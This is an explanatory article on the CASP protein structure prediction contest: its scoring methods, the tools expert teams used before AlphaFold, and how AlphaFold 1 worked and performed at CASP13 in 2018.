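# AlphaFold against expert teams at CASP: how large its lead was and what it says about AI in science

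## The CASP contest, its scores and the question at stake

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test of methods for predicting the shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured or will soon measure, but have not yet made public. Research groups predict those shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold made the most accurate predictions in 2018 and again in 2020. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, built two quite different systems under that name. Their competitors were specialists with advanced software of their own.

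### Proteins, and why their shapes are hard to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link of the chain a residue and the order of the links the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a compact shape, and the arrangement of their atoms in space is the protein's structure. The structure largely determines what the protein can do, such as speeding up a chemical reaction, carrying a signal or holding a cell together.

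Reading a protein's sequence costs much less than measuring its structure, because X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and cryo-electron microscopy all take a lot of skilled work. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, put the number of known protein sequences at about 200 million and the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about 180,000. The number of structures was therefore less than 0.1% of the number of sequences, down from 2% in 2004.

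Computers might be able to fill the gap because, as the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed in 1961, an unfolded protein can fold itself up again. The sequence must therefore contain the information that fixes the structure, though there are exceptions, including proteins with no fixed structure at all. That information is hard to extract. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, report that atom-by-atom simulations of the physics can fold only small proteins, of roughly 10 to 80 residues. Searching through the possible shapes is impractical too, since a chain of 100 residues that tried them at random would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years. Real proteins of one compact unit usually fold in milliseconds to seconds. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this paradox in the 1960s and concluded that proteins must follow restricted pathways. CASP tests only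 predictions of the final shape, so a method can succeed without explaining how the protein folds.

Because predictors could not solve the problem with physics or brute search, they have relied on evidence from other proteins. A *template* is a known structure of a related protein. Similar sequences usually fold into similar shapes, so a modeller can copy the template's framework and repair the parts that differ. How well this works depends on how closely the two proteins are related. Pearce and Zhang give rough figures in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and bonded atoms in a protein mostly sit one to two ångströms apart. When more than half of the residues match, the model's backbone can come within about 1 Å of the true one. When 30 to 50% match, most of the core comes within 2 to 5 Å. Below 30%, accuracy falls sharply, partly because software misaligns the two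 sequences and partly because it often fails to find the useful template at all.

A *multiple sequence alignment* (MSA) includes relatives whose structures nobody has measured, which far outnumber those with known structures. Software collects related sequences, often from many species, and stacks them in rows so that each column holds the residues at one corresponding position. Some columns hardly vary. More usefully, some pairs of columns vary together. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit, and evolution tends to favour a matching change in the other. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (Wuyun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how predictors used these correlated mutations to guess which residues touch. An alignment of few sequences gives a weak signal, so a protein with few known relatives is a hard target even for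 good software.

Many long proteins consist of several compact parts, called *domains*, each of which folds more or less on its own. CASP scores domains separately where it can.

### How a round of CASP works

CASP gets its targets from the laboratories that measure structures. It posts each sequence, and entrants then have a limited time to submit predictions. The organisers' overview of the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), describes the test as double blind because the entrants cannot see the measured structures and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging. CASP also bars assessors from entering the part of the contest they assess (CASP, 2026).

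The organisers check each target for leaks. In the 2018 round, papers about two proteins came out before the deadline, so the organisers cancelled one and moved the other to a track open only to automatic software. They dropped a third after discovering that it was identical to a target from the previous round.

CASP has two classes of entrant. A *server group* is software that receives the sequence and must answer within 72 hours with no human help. An *expert group* may combine human knowledge and machine methods however it likes, and gets longer. Published accounts give experts either two weeks or three, and each figure is right for some year. The deadline was three weeks in 2018 and 2020, the two rounds that AlphaFold won, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers* for 2018 and its *Registration Instructions* for 2020. The *Questions and Answers* for 2024 still give three weeks, but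 the *Registration Instructions* for 2026 give two. CASP followed the usual pattern with the first target of 2018, releasing it on 1 May, closing it to servers on 4 May and closing it to experts on 21 May.

Experts also see the servers' models. Under the rules of 2018 and 2020, CASP released up to 20 server models two days after the server deadline, the 150 that looked best after four days, and all of them after six. An expert group could start from any of these models if it gave credit. For that first target of 2018, the schedule left about eleven days to work with the full set. An expert group could therefore at least match the best server if it could tell which model was best, a problem hard enough that CASP runs a separate category for it.

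The "expert" groups, formerly labelled "human", predicted structures with software, not by eye. Kryshtafovych and colleagues remarked of the 2018 round that human input "now appears to be rare", and the groups' longer deadline also left room for more complex computation. AlphaFold 2 was itself entered as an expert group. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) note in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of the 2020 round, that it submitted no server models. CASP therefore compared AlphaFold's team and its software with other teams and their software.

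Each group may submit up to five models per target and must mark one as its first choice. CASP publishes separate rankings based on the first choices and on the best of the five. If a group's best model isn't its first choice, the group gets full credit for it only in the second kind of ranking. Any figure for a group's lead should therefore be labelled with the ranking it comes from.

In 2018, 98 research groups from 21 countries tested 185 methods at CASP and submitted more than 57,000 predictions across all categories. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000. CASP registered 138 expert entries and 82 servers for the 2020 round, together more than twice the number of research groups, because one laboratory can enter several times. CASP discourages multiple entries but allows them when the methods really differ.

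### GDT_TS, the main score

To score a model, software lays it over the measured structure as closely as it can and checks how far each residue has ended up from its proper place. It takes the position of one atom, the alpha carbon (C<sub>α</sub>), to stand for the whole residue. GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score", then averages four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

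where P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their measured positions, P<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2 Å, and so on for 4 and 8 Å. Take a protein of 100 residues. Suppose that 40 of them lie within 1 Å, 60 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and 95 within 8 Å. The counts are cumulative, so the first 40 are also among the 60, the 80 and the 95. The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75.

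A more familiar measure is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which squares all the distances, averages them and takes the square root. *Including residual contact information into replica-exchange MD simulations significantly enriches native-like conformations* explains that a single misplaced segment can dominate the result. If 95 of a model's 100 residues are 0.5 Å out and a loose tail of five is 20 Å out, its RMSD is 4.5 Å, which looks poor. Its GDT_TS is 95, a much fairer score for a model that is nearly perfect apart from its tail.

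Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had competed in the field, explains what the scores mean in his widely read blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random prediction scores around 20. At about 50 the gross topology is right, meaning that the chain takes roughly the right course through space. At about 70 the topology is accurate, and above 90 the small details start to be right too, including the side chains that stick out from the backbone. These are rules of thumb, and specialists set the thresholds slightly differently. The CASP organisers put random models at 20 to 30 and expect many correct atomic details from about 75, while Bouatta and colleagues consider the overall topology correct only from 70.

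A GDT_TS of 100 is not a realistic goal, because the measured structures contain errors too. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment. They inferred that figure from the level at which the best models of the easiest targets had plateaued in earlier rounds. Bouatta and colleagues set the threshold at 95. In the 2020 models, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponded to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and 80 to about 2.5 Å. GDT_TS uses only the positions of alpha carbons, so it cannot by itself show whether a side chain points the right way. A stricter variant, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å to tell very good models apart.

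The literature on AlphaFold also uses the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* gives the formula:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

Here L is the length of the measured structure, d<sub>i</sub> is the distance by which residue i misses, and the software picks the superposition with the highest total. A residue's contribution to the TM-score falls smoothly as its error grows, whereas GDT_TS uses four sharp cutoffs. A residue in exactly the right place counts as 1, one that misses by d<sub>0</sub> counts as one half, and one that misses by twice d<sub>0</sub> counts as one fifth. The distance d<sub>0</sub> = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8 grows with the protein, from about 3.7 Å at 100 residues to about 6.4 Å at 300, so that long proteins do not score lower merely because they are long. Two structures that score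 above 0.5 have the same general fold.

### Domains and difficulty classes

Assessors may score a protein's domains separately because two domains can often swing relative to each other. A model might have both domains right and the angle between them wrong, and if the software lays the whole chain over the measured structure at once, only one domain can fit. Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment*, divided the targets of 2020 into 96 "evaluation units". They split a protein when groups did clearly better on its parts than on the whole, or when related proteins were known to take up several arrangements. The choice can change scores considerably. For one protein from the tail of a virus, the best models reached 88.0 on the first domain and 89.6 on the rest, but 77.1 on the single merged unit that the assessors settled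 on.

The same team sorted the units into four classes. The 27 "TBM-easy" units (TBM stands for template-based modelling) had a good template that was easy to find, while the 31 "TBM-hard" units had only more distant relatives. For the 23 free-modelling (FM) units, sequence searches found no usable template. The other 15, classed as FM/TBM, were borderline. Only 10 of the 96 units had a new fold. Other proteins often have a shape similar to an FM target's, but the link can't be detected from the sequence.

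Difficulty in this sense depends partly on how well the competitors do. Kinch and colleagues classified each unit by how closely it resembled known structures and how well the top 20 servers had predicted it, so a general improvement in software makes the targets look easier, which had already begun to blur the classes in 2020. Bouatta and colleagues judge, though, that a recently measured structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets, including those that have templates.

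### The summed z-score, which ranks the groups

CASP ranks groups mainly by z-score instead of average GDT_TS, which would give ten points the same weight on a target that everyone got right as on one that almost everyone got wrong. A group's z-score on a target is its GDT_TS minus the average of all groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the groups' scores are spread. A z-score of 0 is average, and a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

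Some entries fail badly, through a software fault or a misjudged method, and a few very low scores would stretch the standard deviation and shrink everyone else's z. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the results page for the 2020 round, sets out the remedy:

1. Calculate z-scores from all the models.
2. Remove every model with a z below −2.0.
3. Calculate the z-scores again from the models that remain.
4. Raise any z below a floor to that floor, which is −2.0 in one version of the table and 0.0 in the other.

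The results are then added up over all targets. Suppose that eight groups score 50 on a target, one scores 90 and one scores 0. At first the leader's z is 2.0 and the failed entry's is −2.4. With the failed entry removed, the leader's z rises to 2.8. The floor also affects the total, because a group that skips a target receives the floor score for it. One group in 2020 submitted a model for only one of the 92 domains in the ranking and scored 0.73 on it. Its total was 0.73 with the floor at zero and −181.27 with the floor at −2.0.

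The summed z-score is good for identifying the winner but much less useful for measuring its lead, because the score depends on how the other groups performed. In the following examples, ten groups attempt one target, and no z-score is low enough for the outlier rule to apply.

| The other nine groups | Leader's GDT_TS | Average of all ten | Standard deviation | Leader's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
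| All score 50 | 90 | 54 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Spread evenly from 30 to 70 | 90 | 54 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| All score 50 | 51 | 50.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

In the first two rows the leader's model and the average are the same, but the z-score drops by almost a third because the other scores are more spread out. In the third row, a one-point lead over nine identical rivals gives the same z-score as a forty-point lead would, since 3.0 is the highest possible in a field of ten. Real fields are bigger and never this uniform, but they do have clusters. The 2020 table lists 146 entries, six of them variants with "tFold" in the name, and all six count towards the average and the spread. AlQuraishi found that table "a little hard to interpret" beyond who had won. GDT_TS itself is a better measure of the size of a lead, and z-scores from different rounds should not be compared as if they were on the same scale.

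### Why the comparison matters

People often test AI against a person working alone, such as a board-game player or an exam candidate. That shows what the AI can do, but it is a poor guide to what the AI adds, because professionals have software, databases and instruments. A system that beats an unaided expert may add little to an expert who already has those tools. CASP is a rare case in which AI competes against well-equipped experts. AlphaFold's rivals had the public archive of structures, enormous sequence databases, the servers' models to start from and, by 2018, neural networks of their own. They also had three weeks per target, and the assessors did not know which team had made which prediction. If AlphaFold still won by a wide margin, that counts against the claim that AI will rarely far exceed people who are using AI. How much it counts is less clear, because the rivals did not have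 AlphaFold itself in 2018 or 2020, so the result does not show whether it would far exceed experts who could use it.

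## How expert teams predicted structures before AlphaFold

AlphaFold's rivals relied on software that they and others had been improving since the 1990s. To make a prediction, a team typically ran a series of programs that searched for related proteins, built thousands of candidate structures and helped pick the five to submit. Team members stepped in where they thought they could do better than the software. These methods improved slowly from about 2002 to 2012 and then quickly, so the teams AlphaFold faced in 2018 were much stronger than they would have been in 2012.

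### Finding relatives and templates

A team started by searching databases for proteins related to the target. Comparing sequences directly finds close relatives but misses distant ones. PSI-BLAST, released in 1997, finds more of the distant ones by repeating the search. As Pearce and Zhang describe it, the program aligns the relatives from its first pass and turns them into a profile, a table of how strongly each position favours each amino acid. It searches again with the profile, adds what it finds to the table and repeats. A position that is glycine in almost every relative then counts far more than one that varies freely.

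Even a good profile misses some distant templates. In 1991 Bowie and colleagues published a method for finding them, which became known as *threading*. A threading program lays the target's sequence along each known structure and scores how well the residues suit their surroundings. An oily residue fits well in the protein's interior, for example, and a charged one fits better on the surface. Some teams ran several threading programs and trusted the templates that the programs agreed on. Alignments can go wrong in many ways, so separate programs seldom make the same mistake.

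### Building models with I-TASSER and Rosetta

I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, starts with the templates that threading finds. It cuts continuous pieces out of several templates and reassembles them in a simulation, building the stretches that no template covers from scratch. The simulation produces many candidate structures, called decoys. The software groups the low-energy decoys by shape, takes the centre of the largest group and compares that rough model with the archive of known structures. This second search can find templates that the sequence alone did not reveal, and these guide another round of assembly. The software then adjusts individual atoms in the lowest-energy result.

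Zhang and Pearce credit I-TASSER as one of the first methods to regularly move templates closer to the true structure. In earlier rounds, assessors had complained that no model was significantly closer to the target than its template. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the organisers' overview of the 2006 round (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007), reports that by then the best model was more accurate than the closest known structure for a majority of template-based targets. Most of the gains were small, but in seven cases the model gained more than about 10% in GDT_TS over the template, compared with four in 2004 and none in 2002.

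When no template existed, many teams used Rosetta, which David Baker's laboratory introduced in 1997. Rosetta uses only very short pieces of known structures. For each stretch of three or nine residues in the target, it collects fragments whose sequence profile and local shape look compatible. It then picks a stretch, replaces its backbone angles with those of a fragment, and recalculates the energy of the whole chain. The energy function favors features of real proteins, such as a compact shape, oily residues on the inside, and strands that pair up into sheets.

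Rosetta uses a procedure called simulated annealing to decide which replacements to keep. In its standard form, the program accepts every change that lowers the energy, and accepts a change that raises it by ΔE with probability

p = e<sup>−ΔE/T</sup>

where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as the run goes on. With ΔE = 2, the program accepts the change 37% of the time at T = 2 but only 2% of the time at T = 0.5. Early on, the chain can therefore climb out of a poor shape, and later it settles. To save time, Rosetta represents each side chain by a single point during this search and leaves the full atomic detail until the end.

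Fragment assembly worked for small proteins. For targets of more than 100 residues, models with the right topology were very rare before 2016, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' overview of the 2016 round. A longer chain has vastly more possible shapes, and the energy function wasn't accurate enough to guide the search to the right one from a very different shape.

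### Choosing among thousands of models

These simulations start from random choices, so teams ran them many times. *BCL::Fold*, which describes a program that assembles whole helices and strands, reports how one team produced its entry in the expert category of 2010. The team generated 50,000 models for each of 58 targets, kept the 10,000 that scored best, and clustered them by shape. It used Rosetta to complete the five best-scoring models and the best model from each of about 20 large clusters. Most of the five submissions came from the centres of the largest clusters. CASP counted the entry as human, although none of these steps required expert judgment.

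Picking the right model was often harder than producing it. Zhang Lab's *I-TASSER and QUARK decoys for single domain proteins in CASP10* reports that in 2012 the models the group's servers submitted were much worse than the best ones they had generated. (QUARK is the group's program for targets without templates.) A common method was to favour models that resembled many others, which fails when the best model is an outlier. By 2016, programs that scored each model on its own did better than this method. The models they picked scored on average only 5 GDT_TS points below the best available. On one target, the servers' models scored from 13 to 73, with 97% of them below 50, and two of the programs still picked the best one.

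### What the experts added

An expert could use facts about the protein that the software ignored. *I-TASSER server for protein 3D structure prediction* mentions the protein's function, the effects of known mutations and the residues that carry out a chemical reaction. If two residues must work together on the same molecule, a model that puts them at opposite ends of the protein is probably wrong. Experts could also help by deciding where one domain ends and the next begins. Two groups told the 2016 organisers that better boundaries had significantly improved their models of targets without templates, and wrong boundaries were still the biggest cause of poor ones.

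Software had been catching up with expert teams for years. *LiveBench-8*, an evaluation of automatic predictors from just before the 2004 CASP round, found that programs combining the output of several servers were already challenging most human experts. Moult and colleagues reported that the gap between experts and servers had narrowed substantially over the three rounds to 2006. In that round, Zhang's server scored at least 5% higher on average than the next-best server and about as well as the best expert groups. *I-TASSER server*, a later paper on the same system, reported that it remained the top-ranked server in every round up to 2014.

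Expert teams kept a lead over automated servers. Kevin Karplus, who ran both a server and an expert entry in 2008, found that the expert entry generally did better. In the slides *human vs. server*, Karplus estimated that the expert entry took about 800 hours of work between May and August, and asked, "Was it worth the effort?" According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, 2022 was the first year that servers filled two of the top three places in any prediction category, so expert groups must have held at least two of those places in every earlier round.

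It is unclear how much of the experts' lead over the servers came from human insight, because the experts usually started from the servers' models and had more time. For example, if one server is best on half of the targets and another is best on the rest, a group that always picks the better model will beat both servers, even if it knows no biology and builds no models itself.

### Foldit and WeFold

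Foldit is better evidence of what people can do by hand. It grew out of Rosetta@home, a screen saver that ran Rosetta on volunteers' computers and showed them the protein as it folded. Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that some volunteers wrote to complain that the computer was doing a bad job and they could do better. He and a computer scientist turned the task into an online puzzle game. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and the game scores the result with Rosetta's energy function. Foldit players therefore also rely on software, though most of them are not scientists.

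Foldit players did best in CASP's refinement category, where entrants try to improve a fairly good model they are given. In *Official CASP results and Exciting Upcoming Puzzle*, a staff member, beta_helix, reported that Foldit made the most accurate prediction of any group for two refinement targets in 2010. The first results two years later also looked good. In *CASP10 update*, beta_helix compared the players' models with those of the Baker laboratory's own expert team and called some of the refinement results "very remarkable".

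The final analysis of the 2012 round was more mixed. Foldit's staff found that players had produced better refinement models than the winning submissions, but that the staff were "very bad at selecting" them. This comparison favors the players because it sets their best model, which the staff could identify only after the answer was public, against models that rival teams had to choose without knowing the answer. Other teams also had better models than the ones they submitted, as Zhang's group found in the same round. Still, the players had evidently produced some good structures, and three Foldit teams had already asked to choose their own submissions.

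Foldit never became a serious contender across the whole of CASP. After the 2018 results came out, beta_helix explained why in *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*, a thread on the game's forum. The game could not handle proteins of more than about 180 residues, which ruled out most targets. Even without that limit, players would have faced about ten puzzles at a time, or had only a few days for each. CASP's rankings also favoured groups that attempted every target in a category. One player in the thread wrote that Foldit "didn't do particularly well" and had created a lot of extra work for the Baker laboratory.

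*Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that, for a target from 2018, players who had only the servers' models to start from could not get close to the true structure. Players who also received a density map, the blurred three-dimensional image that cryo-electron microscopy produces, reached it. A map lets players check by eye whether a piece of the chain fits. Without it, they have only the energy function to guide them, and a better energy score does not always mean a more accurate model.

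In the WeFold collaboration, laboratories combined parts of their methods into joint pipelines, which they entered in CASP. *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction* (2018) covers the entries of 2014 and 2016, and its many contributors include Baker, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt and several of Foldit's developers. Most of the field did not work this way. AlQuraishi's earlier blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), describes two of the strongest academic groups of that year as working independently, competitively and largely in secret, so that nobody combined their separate improvements.

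### A decade of little progress

Models kept getting better over much of the roughly ten years before the 2012 round, but mostly because the databases were growing. AlQuraishi describes the period as one of "almost absolute stagnation". In their overview of the 2014 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2016) separated the effect of larger databases from that of better methods by using servers whose methods had not changed for years.

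The SAM-T08 server had been frozen since 2008 but could search up-to-date databases. Between 2008 and 2014, the best models in each new CASP round did not pull substantially further ahead of it, which suggests that the field's methods had improved little. The organisers got similar results with a second frozen server, and when they replaced the best models with those of the Baker and Zhang expert groups. They then ran the second server on the 2014 targets twice, once with current databases and once with those of six years earlier. The newer data improved some models by as much as 60 GDT_TS points. A biologist who needed a model in 2014 was therefore much better off than in 2008, mainly because the databases had grown.

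Moult and colleagues suggest why the methods had stalled. The accuracy of a template-based model depends mainly on aligning the target correctly with its template. By then programs typically misplaced no more than 10 to 15% of the residues that could be aligned, so little remained to be gained from comparing sequences. For targets without templates, fragment assembly had improved on small proteins but did not extend to larger ones. Still, the share of residues that entrants modelled correctly in regions the main template did not cover rose from about 20% to 30% over the decade, and refinement went from useless to slightly helpful.

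### Coevolution and contact maps

Predictors had long known that knowing which residues touch would help with larger proteins, because the folding software would have far fewer shapes to consider. Two residues usually count as being in contact when their beta carbons, the first atoms of their side chains, lie within 8 Å of each other. A *contact map* is a square grid with one row and one column per residue, with a 1 wherever two residues touch and a 0 everywhere else.

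Since the 1990s, researchers had tried to fill in this grid by looking for columns of the sequence alignment that change together, but typically over 80% of the contacts they predicted at CASP were wrong. Moult and colleagues attribute much of this to "a basic theoretical error". The early methods examined one pair of positions at a time, even though two positions can be correlated without touching.

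Suppose residue A touches B, and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. Opposite charges attract, so A and B have opposite charges in 90% of the related sequences, and so do B and C. A and C will then have the same charge in 82% of the sequences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% by chance. A program that compares only A and C will report a contact that doesn't exist. If it uses only sequences in which B is positive, the correlation disappears, because A and C are then each negative 90% of the time, independently of each other.

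*Direct coupling analysis* makes this correction for all positions at once. In its common form, it fits the alignment with a Potts model, borrowed from statistical physics, which gives each possible sequence a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …, a<sub>L</sub> a probability:

P(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>L</sub>) = (1/Z) × exp( Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) + Σ<sub>i<j</sub> J<sub>ij</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) )

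h<sub>i</sub> is the bias toward each amino acid at position i on its own. J<sub>ij</sub> is the bias toward each combination of amino acids at positions i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the model is fitted to all the correlations together, the couplings A–B and B–C can account for the correlation between A and C, and J for the pair A–C stays near zero. Pairs with strong couplings are the predicted contacts.

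The method needs a lot of data. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair has 21 × 21 possible combinations (twenty amino acids and a gap), so the model has about 2.2 million couplings to estimate. In practice, accurate predictions required at least several hundred suitable sequences. Statisticians and physicists knew how to separate direct from indirect correlations well before several groups applied the idea to proteins around 2010. As sequence databases then grew, the method could be used on more proteins.

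CASP tests contact prediction on the most confident guesses, one for every five residues in the protein, and counts only pairs at least 24 places apart in the sequence. For a protein of 150 residues, that means 30 contacts. The best group's average precision on targets without templates rose as follows:

| Round | Precision | Correct out of 30 | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2012 | 20% or a little more | about 6 | none |
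| 2014 | 27% | about 8 | first use of direct couplings |
| 2016 | 47% | about 14 | direct couplings in wide use |
| 2018 | 70% | 21 | deep neural networks |

In 2014, at least eight of the 29 groups in the contact category used the new technique, according to *New encouraging developments in contact prediction*. Few of that year's hard targets had enough known relatives for it to work. Where it worked, the results were striking. One team built an accurate model of a 256-residue protein without a template, which was well beyond any earlier CASP result.

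Two years later most groups had adopted the method. Half of the 32 template-free targets longer than 100 residues had a model above 50 GDT_TS, the level at which the topology is roughly right. For the protein with the most known relatives, all of the top contact predictions were correct. The best model of that protein scored 80, while 20 server models averaged 39. The team that built the best model had also used the predicted contacts to find templates that sequence searches had missed.

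Template-based models also improved more from 2014 to 2016 than in the preceding ten years, according to CASP. In their overview of the 2016 round, Moult and colleagues point to better alignments and better modelling of regions missing from the main template. Contacts do not seem to have been the direct cause, since these models were no better for proteins with many relatives than for those with few. For template-free targets, AlQuraishi judged the overall advance from 2014 to 2016 to be about as large as the one that made AlphaFold famous in 2018, although the earlier advance "generated few if any headlines".

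### Neural networks in the experts' toolkit

Neural networks were used for contact prediction long before they made much difference. The first ones, in the 1990s, were small and did about as well as the simple correlation methods of the time. Deep networks arrived in the early 2010s but could not beat MetaPSICOV, a shallow network that combined the results of several coupling programs. Pearce and Zhang attribute this partly to the deep networks' limited input. To predict whether two residues touched, the networks used only a small window of sequence around each and ignored the rest of the protein.

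Jinbo Xu's group changed how contacts were predicted with RaptorX-Contact, published in 2017. It treats the contact map as an image in which every pair of residues is a pixel, and it labels all the pixels together, much as vision software marks which parts of a photograph are road or sky. This helps because contacts form patterns. For example, two neighbouring strands touch along their whole length, which produces a diagonal line on the map. A program that processes the whole map can fill a gap in the line or discount an isolated point.

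Xu used a *residual network*, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks possible to train, and Xu's had about 60 hidden layers. It took much the same inputs as other programs, including sequence profiles and couplings from direct coupling analysis, but performed much better, so the network itself probably accounts for most of the gain. It is less certain what such networks learn about proteins, and the organisers of the 2018 round doubted that anyone could usefully analyse it.

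Accounts differ on how much deep learning mattered in 2016. AlQuraishi writes that it displaced the older combination of couplings with Rosetta or I-TASSER around the middle of that year, just before the round's results. In their overview of the 2018 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit the 2016 jump mainly to the proper treatment of indirect correlations and say that deep networks were still being tested then. The two accounts agree about 2018, when several groups used deep networks to reach similar precision, near 70%.

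Deep learning was in common use by 2018. *Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2018), the collected method descriptions for that year's CASP round, includes "a deep-learning approach to protein structure prediction" from a group called DESTINI and a residual network from AlphaContact, a group unrelated to DeepMind. Other academic groups used deep networks to rank finished models. At least one team still called its work "manual prediction". Most of the leading academic methods predicted contacts and folded the protein in separate steps. They used a network to produce the contact map and an older program, such as I-TASSER or Rosetta, to turn it into a structure.

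## AlphaFold 1 at CASP13: how it worked and how far it led

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, as an expert group named A7D. Like the best academic methods, its system, AlphaFold 1, used a deep residual network to interpret a multiple sequence alignment. It differed in what the network predicted and in how the software turned those predictions into a fold. On targets without templates, AlphaFold 1 clearly beat every other group. Over all targets its lead was much smaller, and by the simplest measure it came third.

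### From an alignment to distances

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans et al., 2020) describes the method. AlphaFold searched sequence databases for relatives of the target, aligned them and fitted a Potts model to the alignment, as direct coupling analysis does. Programs such as CCMpred reduce the couplings between two positions to a single number, their overall strength. AlphaFold gave its network both that number and the 484 parameters behind it, along with sequence profiles and information about gaps.

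The network predicted the distance between the beta carbons of every pair of residues. It divided the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 equal bins of about 0.3 Å and gave each bin a probability. Senior and colleagues call the full set of these distributions a *distogram*, short for distance histogram.

A distogram contains much more information than a contact map. On a contact map, residues 9 Å apart and residues 20 Å apart both count as not touching, although the difference matters a great deal for the fold. The width of each distribution is also useful, because the network's narrow predictions were more accurate than its broad ones. Adding up the probabilities of the bins below 8 Å converts a distogram into a contact map. When Senior and colleagues did this after the contest, they got more precise contacts than the two best-ranked entries in CASP's contact category, RaptorX-Contact and TripletRes.

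The network had 220 residual blocks, each with several layers, which made it much deeper than Xu's 2017 network. According to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, it had 21 million parameters. It used *dilated convolutions*, whose filters combine each pixel of the map with pixels two, four or eight places away, rather than with its immediate neighbours as an ordinary small filter does. Information can then cross the map in fewer layers, which helps when residues far apart in the sequence affect each other.

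DeepMind had only 29,427 protein domains to train on, so the team trained the network on squares of 64 by 64 residues, cut at random positions from each protein's full map. One protein could then supply thousands of different examples. The team also computed the inputs from random halves of each alignment, which prepared the network for proteins with few known relatives. To make a prediction, the software covered the whole map with overlapping squares and averaged the results of four separately trained networks.

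### From distances to a fold

The software then had to find one structure that fitted the predictions for all the pairs as well as possible. It therefore turned them into a *potential*, a function that gives a low value to structures that agree with the predictions:

V<sub>distance</sub> = −Σ ln [ P(d<sub>ij</sub> | sequence, MSA) / P(d<sub>ij</sub> | length) ]

The sum covers all pairs of residues i and j, and d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them in the candidate structure. The numerator is the probability from the main network. The denominator, called the *reference state*, comes from a smaller network that DeepMind trained without sequences or alignments. That network received little more than the protein's length, so it estimated how common each distance is in proteins generally.

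The division matters because some distances are common in any protein. Suppose the main network gives a pair of residues a 5% chance of being in the 6 Å bin and the same chance of being in the 16 Å bin, while the reference probabilities are 1% for 6 Å and 5% for 16 Å. Without the correction, both distances would contribute the same amount to the potential. With it, 6 Å contributes −ln(5), about −1.6, and 16 Å contributes 0. The potential then favours 6 Å, the distance for which the alignment supplied evidence.

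The software next fitted a smooth curve through the bins so that the search had a slope to follow. It added a term for the backbone angles, which a similar network predicted, and a term from Rosetta that penalises overlapping atoms. The result was a scoring function specific to one protein, with its lowest values at the folds that best matched the predictions.

To search this landscape, AlphaFold described the backbone by two angles per residue and started from angles drawn from the network's predictions. It then used *gradient descent*, repeatedly calculating how a small change in each angle would alter the potential and moving all the angles slightly downhill. A few hundred steps usually brought the chain to the bottom of a valley. The software made 5,000 such runs for each chain, starting most of them from one of the best structures found so far, with random changes to its angles. Rosetta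 then added the side chains and made final adjustments.

AlphaFold's energy landscape was smooth enough for a simple downhill search. The same search would have worked badly with Rosetta's usual energy function, which is why Rosetta makes so many random moves. The smooth landscape also allowed AlphaFold to fold whole chains, while other groups usually had to guess the domain boundaries first. The one exception was a chain of 1,589 residues, which DeepMind divided by hand.

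Most of AlphaFold's accuracy came from the network's distance predictions. Senior and colleagues tested this on 377 domains that they had kept out of the training set. The average TM-score was about 0.64 with the full potential and 0.266 without the distance term. Removing the reference state, the angle term or the Rosetta term lowered it only slightly. AlQuraishi had written in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, just after the contest, that the reference state evidently had a large effect, but this later test did not support that. The folding step also did not need very fine distances, since accuracy fell only when the team merged the distance bins into fewer than six.

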